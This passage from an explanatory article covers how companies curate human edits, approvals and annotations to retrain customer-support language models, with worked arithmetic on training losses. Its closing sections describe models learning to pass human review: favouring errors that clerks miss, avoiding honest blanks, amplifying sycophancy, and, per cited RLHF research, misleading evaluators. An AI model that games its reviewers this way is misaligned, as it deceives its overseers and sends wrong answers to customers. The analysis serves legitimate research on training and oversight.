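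When two reviewers disagree, a third person can decide, ideally by citing a written rule. If no rule covers the case, the company has found a gap in its guidelines. At Duolingo, annotators flagged such cases, and the team added clarifications when the same doubt kept coming up. It had to decide, for example, how to label "I was vegetarian 10 years ago". Where doubt remained, the senior expert kept the annotator's label. A company choosing training examples can drop the doubtful ones, but if it dropped every difficult case, the model would learn mostly about easy letters.

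### Repetition, limits and guideline versions

A single fault can produce hundreds of nearly identical overrides. If the company trains on all of them, the model learns much about that fault and little about others. For Meta's social chatbots, Nie and colleagues converted conversations into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and removed conversations whose lists were similar. They then adjusted the remaining mix to match the original traffic or a chosen target, so that common kinds of request did not become too rare. They also limited each chatbot character to 3% of the conversations.

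A similar limit on each clerk's share of the corrections keeps the model from copying one person's habits, but it discards too many good examples when data are scarce. If one clerk wrote 20 of the 40 usable corrections, the company would have to drop 18 of them to bring that clerk's share down to 10%. Meta could set a low limit because it had millions of conversations to choose from. A small company should set a higher limit or wait until other clerks have corrected more letters.

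Each example also needs a record of which version of the guidelines the reviewer used. Duolingo's original guidelines were vague, and the revision changed many labels. For instance, "This is a vegetarian restaurant" no longer counted as spoken by a vegetarian. On the relabelled sentences, agreement (kappa) between old and new labels was 0.80 for elderly speakers but only 0.12 for children. For male speakers it was 0.91 in Japanese and 0.03 in English. The team had selected disputed sentences, so labels in the whole collection would probably have changed less. Still, a model trained on both sets without version numbers would get contradictory labels for the same sentences.

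Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by changing their guidelines as little as possible. Their reward model stayed accurate on old batches of labels as they added new ones, which they attribute to the consistent guidelines. A shop that changes its refund period can't avoid the problem this way, so it must be able to find every letter that states the old period, including approved letters that were correct when a clerk sent them.

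Older examples that are still valid are worth keeping. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues found that training on a mix of old and new annotations, rather than new ones alone, raised search precision by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones.

### Airbnb's agent-in-the-loop system

Airbnb's system asks support agents for much of this information while they work. The 40 agents who annotated more than 5,000 cases did about 11 a day each, in a message channel where customers expected a reply within hours. Three models produced each draft. The first searched about 10,000 documents for 75 candidates, the second ranked these and passed on the best eight, and the third wrote the reply. The four kinds of annotation were for different models, so a missing document didn't have to count against the model that wrote the reply.

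Human experts and a language model checked the annotations by comparing them with the replies the agents had sent. The agreement scores below, for the older offline procedure and for live annotation, are averages of the experts' and the model's scores.

| What the agent recorded | Model it helped to train | Agreement, offline | Agreement, live | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two drafts was better, and by how much | Writing | 0.64 | 0.83 | 1.3 minutes |
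| Whether to use the draft, and why | Writing | 0.72 | 0.78 | 1.0 minute |
| Whether each document was relevant | Search and ranking | 0.44 | 0.92 | 1.9 minutes |
| Which knowledge was missing | Search and ranking | not measured | not compared | 1.6 minutes |

The largest improvement was in judging documents. One likely reason is that agents must find the policy that applies in order to solve a case, whereas offline annotators label documents for cases they are not handling.

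Besides shortening the update cycle to weeks, live annotation produced better models on every measure:

| Measure | Before | Trained on offline annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (relevant documents found among the 75) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision (share of the top eight that were relevant) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| Helpfulness | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
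| Citation accuracy | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

Citation accuracy is the number of documents that both the model and a person cited, divided by the number that either cited. If the model cites two documents, the person cites three and they have one in common, the score is 1/4, so an average of 0.134 is still low. The test cases also came from live annotation, which may favour the model trained on it. In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33%, and agents' use of the drafts rose by 4.5%.

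Before training, an LLM judge filtered the annotations. It removed examples in which the reply did not follow its instructions well, and it flagged conflicts between an agent's annotations and actions. Filtering eliminated 14.3% of the search and ranking examples and 34.5% of the writing examples. Zhao and colleagues then trained the same models on the same batches with and without the filter.

| Measure | Without filter | With filter |
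|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision | 0.394 | 0.402 |
| Helpfulness | 0.696 | 0.703 |
| Citation accuracy | 0.112 | 0.131 |
| Correctness of the reply | 0.880 | 0.880 |

Only recall and citation accuracy clearly improved. The filter removed over a third of the writing examples without making replies less helpful or less correct, so those examples added little to either measure. Without the filter, live annotations gave the same recall, precision and citation accuracy as the human-reviewed offline annotations, so the advantage of live annotation on recall and citation accuracy seems to depend on the filter.

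Airbnb also tested whether agents have to annotate during the conversation. In about 2,000 cases, agents annotated either immediately or after the conversation had ended. The delay made little difference to three of the four kinds of annotation. For missing knowledge, the agreement score was 76.5% with immediate annotation and 63.9% with delayed. These figures average the language model's score, which was 18.5 points higher with immediate annotation, and the human reviewers' score, which was only 6.5 points higher, so the benefit is probably real but its size is uncertain. Zhao and colleagues recommend asking about missing knowledge immediately, where response times allow, and leaving the rest for later. In the kettle case, the clerk would note the phone call immediately, before forgetting where the news of the voucher came from.

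Another experiment compared two ways of choosing examples for the writing model. Training on drafts that agents had marked as better or significantly better raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered citation accuracy from 0.123 to 0.109. Training only on preferred drafts that an agent had also chosen to use gave a helpfulness of 0.718 and a citation accuracy of 0.137. The decision to use a draft adds a practical test, because an agent may prefer the more fluent of two drafts without being willing to send it.

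This second condition lost two thirds of the gain in helpfulness. The loss may matter less than it appears, because part of the helpfulness score came from a model that Airbnb had trained on human preferences. Training the writing model on preferences would probably raise that score whether or not it served customers better.

### Airbnb's note-writing system

A second Airbnb system learns from ordinary edits, without a separate annotation form. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes short notes about a case while the support agent is still dealing with the customer. Agents can correct the notes, and the software saves both the original and edited versions.

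Some edits reflected an agent's preferences or the needs of a single case, so the team did not assume that every edit was an improvement. A language model judged whether each edited note was correct and complete, and people checked a sample. A stronger model rewrote the notes that failed. After a further comparison, the team kept only pairs in which the later version was clearly better, and trained the note-writing model on 8,000 of these preference pairs.

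On 1,200 conversations, the overall score rose from 0.879 to 0.885. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.28 to 0.96 percentage points, so the improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Almost all of it came from completeness, which rose from 0.824 to 0.842. Truthfulness was already 0.995 and could hardly rise further, while conciseness stayed about the same.

Wu and colleagues did not train a model on the unfiltered edits, so we can't tell from their results how much the selection contributed. They also used GPT-4o to judge completeness and truthfulness. In a separate test on 522 cases, scored against an expert's labels, GPT-4o's F1 scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 and human annotators' from 0.33 to 0.64. GPT-4o is therefore a reasonable replacement for those annotators, but it still made many mistakes on the flaws that matter, and the team acknowledges that its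 judgements may be biased.

### Do the labels have to agree?

The case for strict curation rests on the assumption that cleaner labels produce better models. Nie and colleagues tested this for one kind of uncertainty, disagreement between annotators. For each pair of chatbot replies, three people independently judged which was more engaging. The researchers trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three people agreed, every label including the conflicting ones, or one randomly chosen label per pair. They measured accuracy against unanimous labels and, separately, against single random labels.

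| Training labels | Accuracy against unanimous labels | Accuracy against random labels |
|---|---|---|
| No training on these data | 66.8% | 59.0% |
| Unanimous only | 70.9% | 59.0% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| One random label per pair | 71.0% | 60.2% |

Random labels trained the model as well as unanimous ones. In a second type of reward model, which reads both replies together, unanimous labels led by only 0.4 percentage points (72.9% against 72.5%). But the improvement from training was visible only with the unanimous labels, because the scores in the last column barely changed.

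An example shows how both results can be true. Suppose one reply in each pair really is better, and each of three annotators picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. All three agree on 0.8³ + 0.2³, or 52%, of the pairs, and they are right about 98% of those. Requiring unanimity therefore improves the labels but discards almost half the pairs. Using one randomly chosen annotator's label keeps every pair, and because the 20% of labels that are wrong follow no pattern, their effects largely cancel out in training.

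Requiring unanimity looks even worse if the company has a fixed labeling budget. With 3,000 labels, it could have three people judge each of 1,000 pairs and keep the roughly 520 on which they all agree, or have one person judge each of 3,000 pairs and keep them all.

Wrong labels do not cancel out in a test. If the model is right with probability a, each label is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, then:

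measured accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

With p at 0.8, a real improvement from 67% to 71% appears as one from 60.2% to 62.6%. Noisy labels multiply every improvement by 2p − 1, here 0.6, and the smaller difference is easy to miss with a small test set. In Meta's data, the improvement shrank even more, perhaps because many of the disputed pairs had no clearly better reply.

Nie and colleagues warn that their experiment concerned engagement, which is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement. One possible reason is that the calculation assumes reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but clerks who learned the same outdated refund period will all make the same one. Training on their letters would teach the model the wrong period, however many letters there were. Requiring unanimity wouldn't catch the error, because these clerks would agree with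 one another, so someone would have to compare the letters with the current policy.

Airbnb's results suggest that the best degree of strictness can differ even within one system. The search model did best when trained on both the labels reviewers had confirmed and those they had disputed, while the ranking model did best on the confirmed labels alone. Zhao and colleagues report these as observations from training and give no figures, so the size of the differences is unclear. A firm can still apply the general lesson from both companies by reserving its most careful labelling for the test set and training on a larger, less tidy collection, as long as it has checked the facts.

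### What curation costs

Judging a correction can take much longer than making it. When Jeong and colleagues had nurse practitioners assess changes to medical summaries, 75 judgements took 22.5 hours, or 18 minutes each. At that pace, a second reviewer would need 26 hours to judge October's 87 overrides. The clerks made them all in under four hours, if each took two and a half minutes like the kettle letter. A shop's letters should be quicker to judge than medical summaries, but the company would still have reason to check only a sample.

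At Airbnb, the median times for the four steps add up to just under six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for each agent. Some cases took far longer, so the averages add up to ten minutes per case, or nearly two hours a day, even without the most extreme times. Airbnb reports that the agents who annotated were about as productive as colleagues who did not. But the study was fairly short, and Zhao and colleagues warn that agents might tire of the extra work.

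Gao and colleagues could not afford two annotators for each of the 11 languages they relabelled, so they could not measure how often two people would agree under the new guidelines. Duolingo now also uses those guidelines as instructions for a language model, so labelling that once took about two weeks takes about three hours.

### Whose judgement the set contains

Curation replaces the judgements of many clerks with those of the people who write the guidelines and settle disputes. This helps when clerks apply the refund rules differently. The benefit is less clear when a manager removes one clerk's warmer tone as personal taste, because customers may have liked it. At Duolingo, the shared guidelines reflected an average across languages and could overrule labels that made sense locally. For instance, a reference to driving may suggest an adult speaker in one country but not in another where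 teenagers can drive.

An LLM judge used as the filter applies a single model's standard to every example. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a system in which the same LLM grader checks the quality of training examples and later scores the model's answers in reinforcement learning. The team values having the same standard in both stages, but the grader's mistakes also affect both. If the grader overlooks a type of bug, code with that bug passes the filter, and the model later loses no reward for writing more of it.

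A filter can also discard good corrections, since LLM judges often miss real improvements. In Airbnb's comparison, models did no worse without the discarded examples, but average scores could hide the loss of a few rare and valuable corrections. The mail-order company can check for this by giving clerks a random sample of rejected examples, mixed with accepted ones and without the judge's verdicts. If the clerks judge many of the rejected corrections to be right, the company should loosen the filter or stop using it for that type of case.

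## How a correction changes the model

After sorting, the kettle letter is ready for training, with the return request deleted and the voucher removed. Shortened, the draft reads, "We are sorry about the cracked lid. We will refund you in full. Please post the kettle back to us. Kind regards". The final text omits only the third sentence. The company can train on this edit in several ways, which differ in how much the model learns besides the correction.

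### Imitating the final text

A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning makes the tokens of the final text more likely by reducing this loss:

loss = −Σ ln p(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is the customer's message with any documents the software supplied, and yⱼ is the token at position j of the final text. p is the probability the model gives this token, given x and the tokens before it. Σ sums the loss over all tokens.

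The draft and the final text first differ after "refund you in full". Suppose the model gives "Please" a probability of 90% at this point and "Kind" only 5%. The clerk's version continues with "Kind", which adds −ln 0.05, or 3.0, to the loss. If the final text has 40 other tokens and the model gives each a probability of 90%, they add 40 × 0.105, or 4.2. More than half of the loss therefore comes from wording that nobody wanted to change.

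The imbalance is worse if the clerk discards the draft and writes a new letter. The model might give each token of the clerk's phrasing a probability of only 40%, so the wording adds 36.7 to the loss while the correction still adds 3.0. The loss formula doesn't distinguish the rule about damaged goods from the clerk's way of apologising, so the model learns both.

Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, trained Qwen3-32B to follow instructions about its reasoning, such as to reason in Chinese. An automatic editor found the first place where the model broke the instruction and replaced as little text as possible, on average fewer than two tokens. The model continued from the corrected text, and the editor made further replacements if necessary. The training loss covered only the replaced tokens, with a penalty that kept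 the model close to its original behaviour elsewhere.

| Training | Followed the reasoning instruction | Correct on hard mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 61% |
| Imitating the model's own edited texts in full | 40% | 61% |
| Imitating full texts from a GPT model | 92% | 43% |
| Only the edited tokens | 87% | 57% |
| Only the edited tokens, with new attempts during training | 97% | 59% |

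The rise from 40% to 87% comes from the same edited texts, so the main change was where the loss applied. Imitating a GPT model's texts taught the model the instruction well but lowered its mathematics score by 18 points, although the training was not about mathematics. These results fit the two versions of the kettle letter. Familiar words dilute the correction when the model imitates its own edited draft, while imitating somebody else's letter changes much more in the model than the correction calls for.

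The company could likewise train only on "Kind" at the point where the draft had "Please". This works when an edit is short and has a clear location, but not when a clerk reorganises a whole letter. The benefit may also be narrow. On kinds of instruction absent from training, the model trained with new attempts complied only 34% of the time, compared with 68% for the model trained on a fixed set of edits.

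### Comparing the draft with the final text

A preference pair keeps the draft in training as the worse answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely used loss for such pairs, known as DPO:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

- x is the customer's message, y⁺ the final text and y⁻ the draft
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole text y
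- π₀(y|x) is the probability from a frozen copy of the model made before this training
- σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1
- β controls how strongly the method ties the model to the frozen copy

Each inner logarithm measures how much more likely the model has become to produce a text since training began. DPO uses this as the text's score. It then converts the difference between two texts' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other, using the same formula as reward models, so it needs no separate reward model.

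The shared opening of the two letters cancels out in the comparison because the model gives it the same probability in both. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose training changes only the choice after "refund you in full" and β is 0.1.

| | "Kind" | "Please" | Anything else | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.69 |
| After a useful step | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.51 |
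| After a harmful step | 2% | 0.67% | 97.3% | 0.51 |

Before training, both logarithms are 0, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The useful step makes "Kind" 12 times as likely, so its logarithm rises to 2.48. It also reduces the probability of "Please" to 22% of its earlier value, so that logarithm falls to −1.50. The loss is then −ln σ(0.1 × 3.98), or 0.51. DPO also gives this pair less weight in the next step, 0.4 instead of 0.5, because the model now ranks the two letters better.

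The harmful step reduces the loss just as much, even though it makes the clerk's version less likely. The DPO loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the clerk's version and the draft, so both can become less likely as long as the draft's likelihood falls further. The model might now nearly always write "Could you send the kettle back?", which repeats the draft's mistake in different words.

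In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens in practice. When they trained models to prefer the answer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" often rose sharply. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. They attribute the problem to pairs whose texts have similar internal representations in the model, because making one text less likely also makes the other less likely. *BPO* (2025) adds that making one particular good text more likely is harder than making a bad text less likely, since any other wording can replace the bad text.

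Removing the most similar pairs prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiments, and worked better than adding the fine-tuning loss to DPO. But a company that trains on edits would lose useful data this way, because the smallest edits produce very similar pairs and also show most clearly what was wrong. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a different solution for answers that shared the same reasoning and differed only in format. The developers computed the loss only on the formatting, so that training did not penalise sound reasoning in the rejected answer.

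### Shortcuts through length and style

In a set of edits, the better text always comes from a clerk and the worse one from the model. Any habit that distinguishes clerks from the model therefore predicts which text wins, whether or not it makes letters better. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well one such habit predicts the winner:

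accuracy = ½ + ½ × |share of better texts with the habit − share of worse texts with it|

Suppose clerks end 80% of their own letters with "Best wishes", and the model ends 10% of its drafts that way. Given one of each, a rule that picks the letter with "Best wishes", and guesses when both or neither have it, identifies the clerk's letter 85% of the time. The model can therefore lower its DPO loss by learning the sign-off instead of the refund rules, and more letters from the same clerks would not fix this.

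Curci and colleagues tested training on pairs in which a large model always wrote the better text and a small model wrote the worse one. Training a small model called OLMo2 on these pairs lowered its average score on four benchmarks by 0.1 points. Training it on pairs written by many models and ranked by an LLM judge raised the score by 4.8 points. Using more models to write the pairs, without a judge, recovered part of the gain for most of the models they trained.

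The formula assumes that the two texts are independent, so it suits replaced letters better than edited ones. An edit usually leaves the sign-off alone, so the same habit appears in both versions. But edits can still change letters in a consistent way. If clerks mostly delete things, the better letter is usually the shorter one, and the model may learn brevity instead of the refund rules. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes this effect with factual answers, which tend to be shorter because they leave out false statements. The model trained with DPO learned this difference and produced much shorter answers.

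A common precaution is to drop pairs whose two texts differ greatly in length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* allows a difference of about 10%, and *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) allows 100 words, a limit that would exclude hardly any pairs of short customer letters. *Every FLOP Counts* found that penalising length directly could hold back the long answers that complex tasks require.

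The company can also let the model write both texts. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight what they disliked in an answer and say why. The model then rewrote the answer one flaw at a time, and each step gave a pair of texts, before and after the fix. Highlighting and explaining took annotators only 9% longer than picking the better of two answers. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 277 annotated answers, had people compare the results, and scored them with the Elo system from chess, in which a higher score means more wins.

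| Training | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Imitating the final rewrites | 1377 |
| Pairs of two separate answers | 1465 |
| Original answer against final rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting as a pair | 1634 |

The rewrites helped a great deal when used in preference pairs, but not at all when the model was trained to imitate them. The difference between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 40 prompts and four judges. Ordinary DPO sometimes collapsed on the stepwise pairs, which fits Razin and colleagues' warning about pairs of similar texts. The best results came from a DPO variant designed for pairs that differ only slightly.

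### Thorough and partial editors

A system can learn from edits without retraining its model. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework that treats a user's edits as a penalty and tries to infer the preference behind them. A system of this kind might infer "don't ask for cheap damaged goods back" from the kettle letter and follow that rule in later drafts while the model stays frozen.

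Misra and colleagues used the same writing tasks to compare training methods. A language model played the users, each with hidden preferences such as bullet points or a formal greeting. Thorough editors corrected a text to match all their preferences, while partial editors applied only some each time. The test always used thorough editors. The scores below measure the amount of editing relative to the text's length, so lower is better.

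| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, partial editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, partial editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating final texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and final text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

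For summaries, imitation was much more useful when the editors were thorough than when they were partial. DPO depended less on thoroughness, as the theory of Misra and colleagues predicts, but with thorough editors it produced worse summaries than no training did. Training on the sum of the two losses was clearly best for summaries but had no advantage for emails. The last row describes a system that tries all three trained models on users and increasingly picks the one whose texts need the fewest edits. It avoided very bad results in all four settings, though it was never the best.

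The models trained with DPO, alone or in combination, also tended to repeat themselves up to the length limit, and the team cut off the repetition before scoring. Each figure averages three runs with simulated users, so the table is weak evidence of which method would work best with real clerks' edits. At Airbnb, Wu and colleagues used checked edits both as examples to imitate and in preference pairs.

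### Approvals and other single ratings

An approved draft has no second text to compare it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a loss that needs only a label of good or bad for each text. They named it after the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the loss in a form equivalent to this:

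loss for a good text = λ₁ × (1 − σ(β × (r − z)))

loss for a bad text = λ₂ × (1 − σ(β × (z − r)))

As in DPO, r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to produce the text than when training began. The reference point z reflects how far the model's answers have drifted overall. Training pushes r above z for good texts and below it for bad ones, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each label counts.

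KTO did as well as DPO or better on models with one to 30 billion parameters, and matched it with up to 90% fewer good examples. The mail-order company has the opposite imbalance, with 913 approvals in October and only 40 drafts whose errors are suitable for training. To balance them, it would have to weight each bad draft about 23 times as heavily as an approval.

The greater danger is treating every approval as evidence that the draft was good. Since 40 of October's approved letters were wrong, training with equal weights would reward as many wrong drafts as it penalised. The ratio is worse for hard errors, most of which the clerks approved. Giving the bad drafts more weight would reduce the damage. But if every clerk overlooks the outdated refund deadline, every draft containing it is logged as good, and no choice of weights can correct that. The company can avoid the problem by counting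 an approval as evidence only when a second reviewer has confirmed it, and leaving the other approved drafts unlabelled.

### Training on the reason

The clerk also left a reason, "no return needed for damaged goods". None of the losses so far uses it, although it states a rule that applies to many other letters. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Corrected Actions* whether such explanations help to train agents, here meaning models that complete tasks over many steps.

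Four models acted as agents that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop, or looked for products in a simulated online store. The language model Gemma 4 31B reviewed each step with access to the answer key. For each wrong step, it wrote a critique explaining what was wrong and what the agent should have done. The training example kept the mistake, added a message that the step was wrong, and had the agent write the critique followed by the correct step. In later use, the agent received no such messages and wrote no critiques.

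The table shows success on new tasks, averaged over the four models and both types of task:

| Training on wrong steps | Success |
|---|---|
| No training | 42.8% |
| Correct step only, mistake removed | 51.2% |
| Correct step only, mistake left in | 52.5% |
| Critique only | 57.4% |
| Critique and correct step | 59.5% |

Agents that learned only to explain their mistakes did better than agents that learned only the correct steps. Adding critiques helped in all eight combinations of model and task type. The average advantage over training on corrected steps was 8.4 points, but it falls to 5.6 without one small model's 27-point gain in the online store.

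The critic's knowledge was essential. When Zeng and colleagues took away the critic's answer key, the three smaller models lost an average of 7.5 points on the customer-service tasks. The smallest fell to 34.2%, slightly below the 35.9% it had reached with correct steps alone. A clerk who has looked up the order and the rules is closer to the informed critic. But clerks write short, hurried notes, some of them mistaken, and Zeng and colleagues did not test reasons written by people.

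In another test, the critic also corrected the trained agents during use. In the online store, the agents needed far fewer corrections than before training, but their success rate with the critic's help fell from about 80% to between 68% and 75%, apparently because the critic was missing errors that had become more damaging. On the customer-service tasks, success with the critic's help rose by three to five points.

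### When a person takes over

A clerk may also take over partway through a conversation, for example when a chatbot has asked a customer for the same order number three times. Robotics researchers have studied such takeovers for years, because a person next to a robot can take the controls when it gets stuck.

A robot that learns only from demonstrations of good work rarely sees how to recover from a mistake, so after one slip it is in an unfamiliar situation and likely to slip again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this in 2011 with dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The robot acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the robot trains on these answers and the earlier data before its next attempt. In theory, the total error then grows in proportion to the number of steps in a task, not the square of that number.

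Software agents can have the same problem. Zeng and colleagues trained three small models on successful runs by the larger Gemma model. In an online store, the trained models succeeded 15% to 19% of the time, less often than before the training. They had learned to search like Gemma but not when to stop and buy. On customer-service tasks, training on Gemma's runs did help.

DAgger relies on the expert giving good answers. RLIF, a method from 2023, instead learns from a person's decision to take over from the model. It penalizes the situations just before a takeover, and the model learns to avoid them through reinforcement learning. The person doesn't have to act perfectly after taking over, but the timing of the takeover has to indicate where the model is going wrong.

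Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) examined both assumptions in *Q-OIL*, with eight people supervising a simulated robot. The supervisors usually took over after progress had stalled for a while, and the robot's last action before a takeover was typically no worse than its actions at other times. Similarly, the clerk in the chatbot example steps in after the third request for the order number, though it is no worse than the second. In the study, the supervisors' corrections were also worse than demonstrations.

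The Q-OIL method gives the robot a bonus for the actions people take after stepping in, so that it tries similar actions without having to copy them exactly. But a robot that earns a bonus after each takeover might learn to get into trouble. Q-OIL therefore estimates the value of later situations from the task reward alone, so the bonus doesn't raise the estimated value of the mistakes before a takeover.

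In a test with four people and simulated robots, Q-OIL learned faster than DAgger's successor HG-DAgger, and RLIF failed to learn within the time allowed. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts at putting a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, while a method combining imitation of the corrections with reinforcement learning never succeeded. At pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded 70% of the time and the combined method 30%, but each had only ten attempts.

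*BEE* (2026) measures how consistent people's corrections to a robot are in each direction of movement. The robot follows the corrections closely where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. The paper reports an average success rate of 91.2% with human corrections, compared with 57.5% and 42.1% for two other methods. The equivalent for letters would be to follow the clerks closely on return requests, since they all delete these for cheap damaged goods, and loosely on sign-offs, where their edits vary.

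### What the model should keep doing

The company's 40 corrections come only from letters where the model made a mistake. Suppose ten of them concern cheap damaged goods, and in each the clerk deleted a return request. If none of the 40 shows that a return request is sometimes right, the trained model may also stop asking customers to return damaged €400 coffee machines, which the company wants back.

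Approved letters can supply the missing half of the rule, especially if the company picks ones that resemble the corrections, such as letters that rightly ask for an expensive machine back. Zeng and colleagues measured how much such examples matter by changing the weight on steps the critic had judged correct. One model succeeded on 60.3% of customer-service tasks when a correct step counted a tenth as much as a corrected one. Its success rate fell to 53.2% without the correct steps. It was also lower, at 54.7%, when correct steps counted half as much as corrected ones, perhaps because the model then mostly practised what it already did.

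At a weight of one tenth, 400 approved letters would count as much as the 40 corrections. The best ratio for letters may differ, so the company should compare several on a gold set that includes cases the old model handled well. A test of only past failures would not reveal that the model had stopped generating requests for coffee machines.

Examples from earlier rounds help the model keep skills that the latest letters don't need, such as handling Christmas returns in June. DAgger keeps its earlier data for each new round, and Airbnb's search model improved on both old and recent cases when it trained on a mixture. In robotics, *ESI* (2026) describes RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions. But mixing doesn't always help. When Zeng and colleagues replaced half of their critique data with an expert's successful runs, two models improved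 by about seven and eight points on the customer-service tasks, while a third lost four.

Old letters also need checking against the current rules, or training on the mixture will bring back the 30-day refund period. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one Yakovleva and colleagues used, doesn't require old letters. But it preserves the model's earlier behavior, including the mistakes that clerks overlooked.

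## When the model learns to pass review

Suppose the mail-order company retrains its model every month on its clerks' decisions. The model drafts letters, hurried clerks approve most of them, and the company labels the approved drafts as good. Training then rewards the next model for writing drafts like these. Because some of the approved drafts are wrong, retraining can preserve the model's errors and can also push it towards errors that clerks don't notice.

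### Missed errors and unnoticed errors

Random labeling errors do limited harm in training, but the errors that clerks approve tend to be systematic. For example, many letters may give the same outdated refund deadline. Beck and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people's errors are more systematic when they start from a machine's suggestion than when they work alone.

Training on approvals also favours errors that clerks miss over errors they catch. Suppose clerks catch 90% of easy-to-spot errors and 15% of hard-to-spot ones, and override 3% of correct drafts. If an approved draft earns a reward of 1 and an overridden draft earns 0, the average reward is 0.10 for an easy-to-spot error, 0.85 for a hard-to-spot error and 0.97 for a correct draft. Replacing an easy-to-spot error with a correct answer therefore raises the average reward by 0.87, while replacing it with a hard-to-spot error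 raises it by 0.75, or 86% as much. If the correct answer is difficult to produce, the model may learn to make the hard-to-spot error instead.

The same reward discourages the model from leaving blanks for information it doesn't have. Suppose 100 letters need a refund deadline that the model can't look up. It gives the right deadline in 20, gives an outdated one in 40, and leaves a blank for the clerk in 40. The clerks fill in every blank correctly, and each of these counts as an override. They treat the other letters as before, approving about 19 right drafts and 34 outdated ones. A model that imitates only these approved drafts will never leave a blank, and about 64% of its deadlines will be outdated. On the next 100 letters, overrides fall from 47 to 11, while wrong deadlines sent to customers rise from 34 to 54.

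*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives a similar condition for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Training makes a model agree with users' false beliefs more often when such agreement is more common among the highest-scoring answers than among all the starting model's answers. The outdated deadlines meet this condition because they appear in 40% of the drafts and 64% of the approved ones. Hard errors across all of the company's letters do not, because they appear in 4% of all drafts and 3.7% of approved ones. A company that looks only at the overall average could therefore miss a growing problem with one type of request.

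### One round of retraining

At these catch rates, the clerks override 87 of the 1,000 drafts: 54 of the 60 with easy errors, 6 of the 40 with hard errors, and 27 that were right. The table compares this with two possible results of retraining. In the first, easy errors fall from 60 to 6 and the number of hard errors stays the same. In the second, easy errors also fall to 6, but 20 of the errors that were easy become hard.

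| Per 1,000 drafts | Before retraining | Easy errors corrected | Some easy errors became hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| Hard errors | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Overrides | 87 | 40 | 42 |
| Share of overrides that were justified | 69% | 28% | 34% |
| Errors that reach customers | 40 | 35 | 52 |

In the middle column, overrides fall by more than half, but errors that reach customers fall by less than a seventh. The clerks' catch rate drops from 60% to 25%, although they work as before, because most of the remaining errors are the kind they miss.

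The override rate is a poor target because the two retrained models have almost the same rate, yet one sends customers fewer errors than the old model and the other sends more. Clerks can also lower the rate by reading less carefully.

Overrides also need more checking as the model improves, because a smaller share of them is justified, but the middle column has fewer than half as many to check. A better model may also leave reviewers with less to add. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. They concluded that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models become more capable.

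### Do models become more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to detect. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the story questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the programming model when its program passed two simple tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on such tests.

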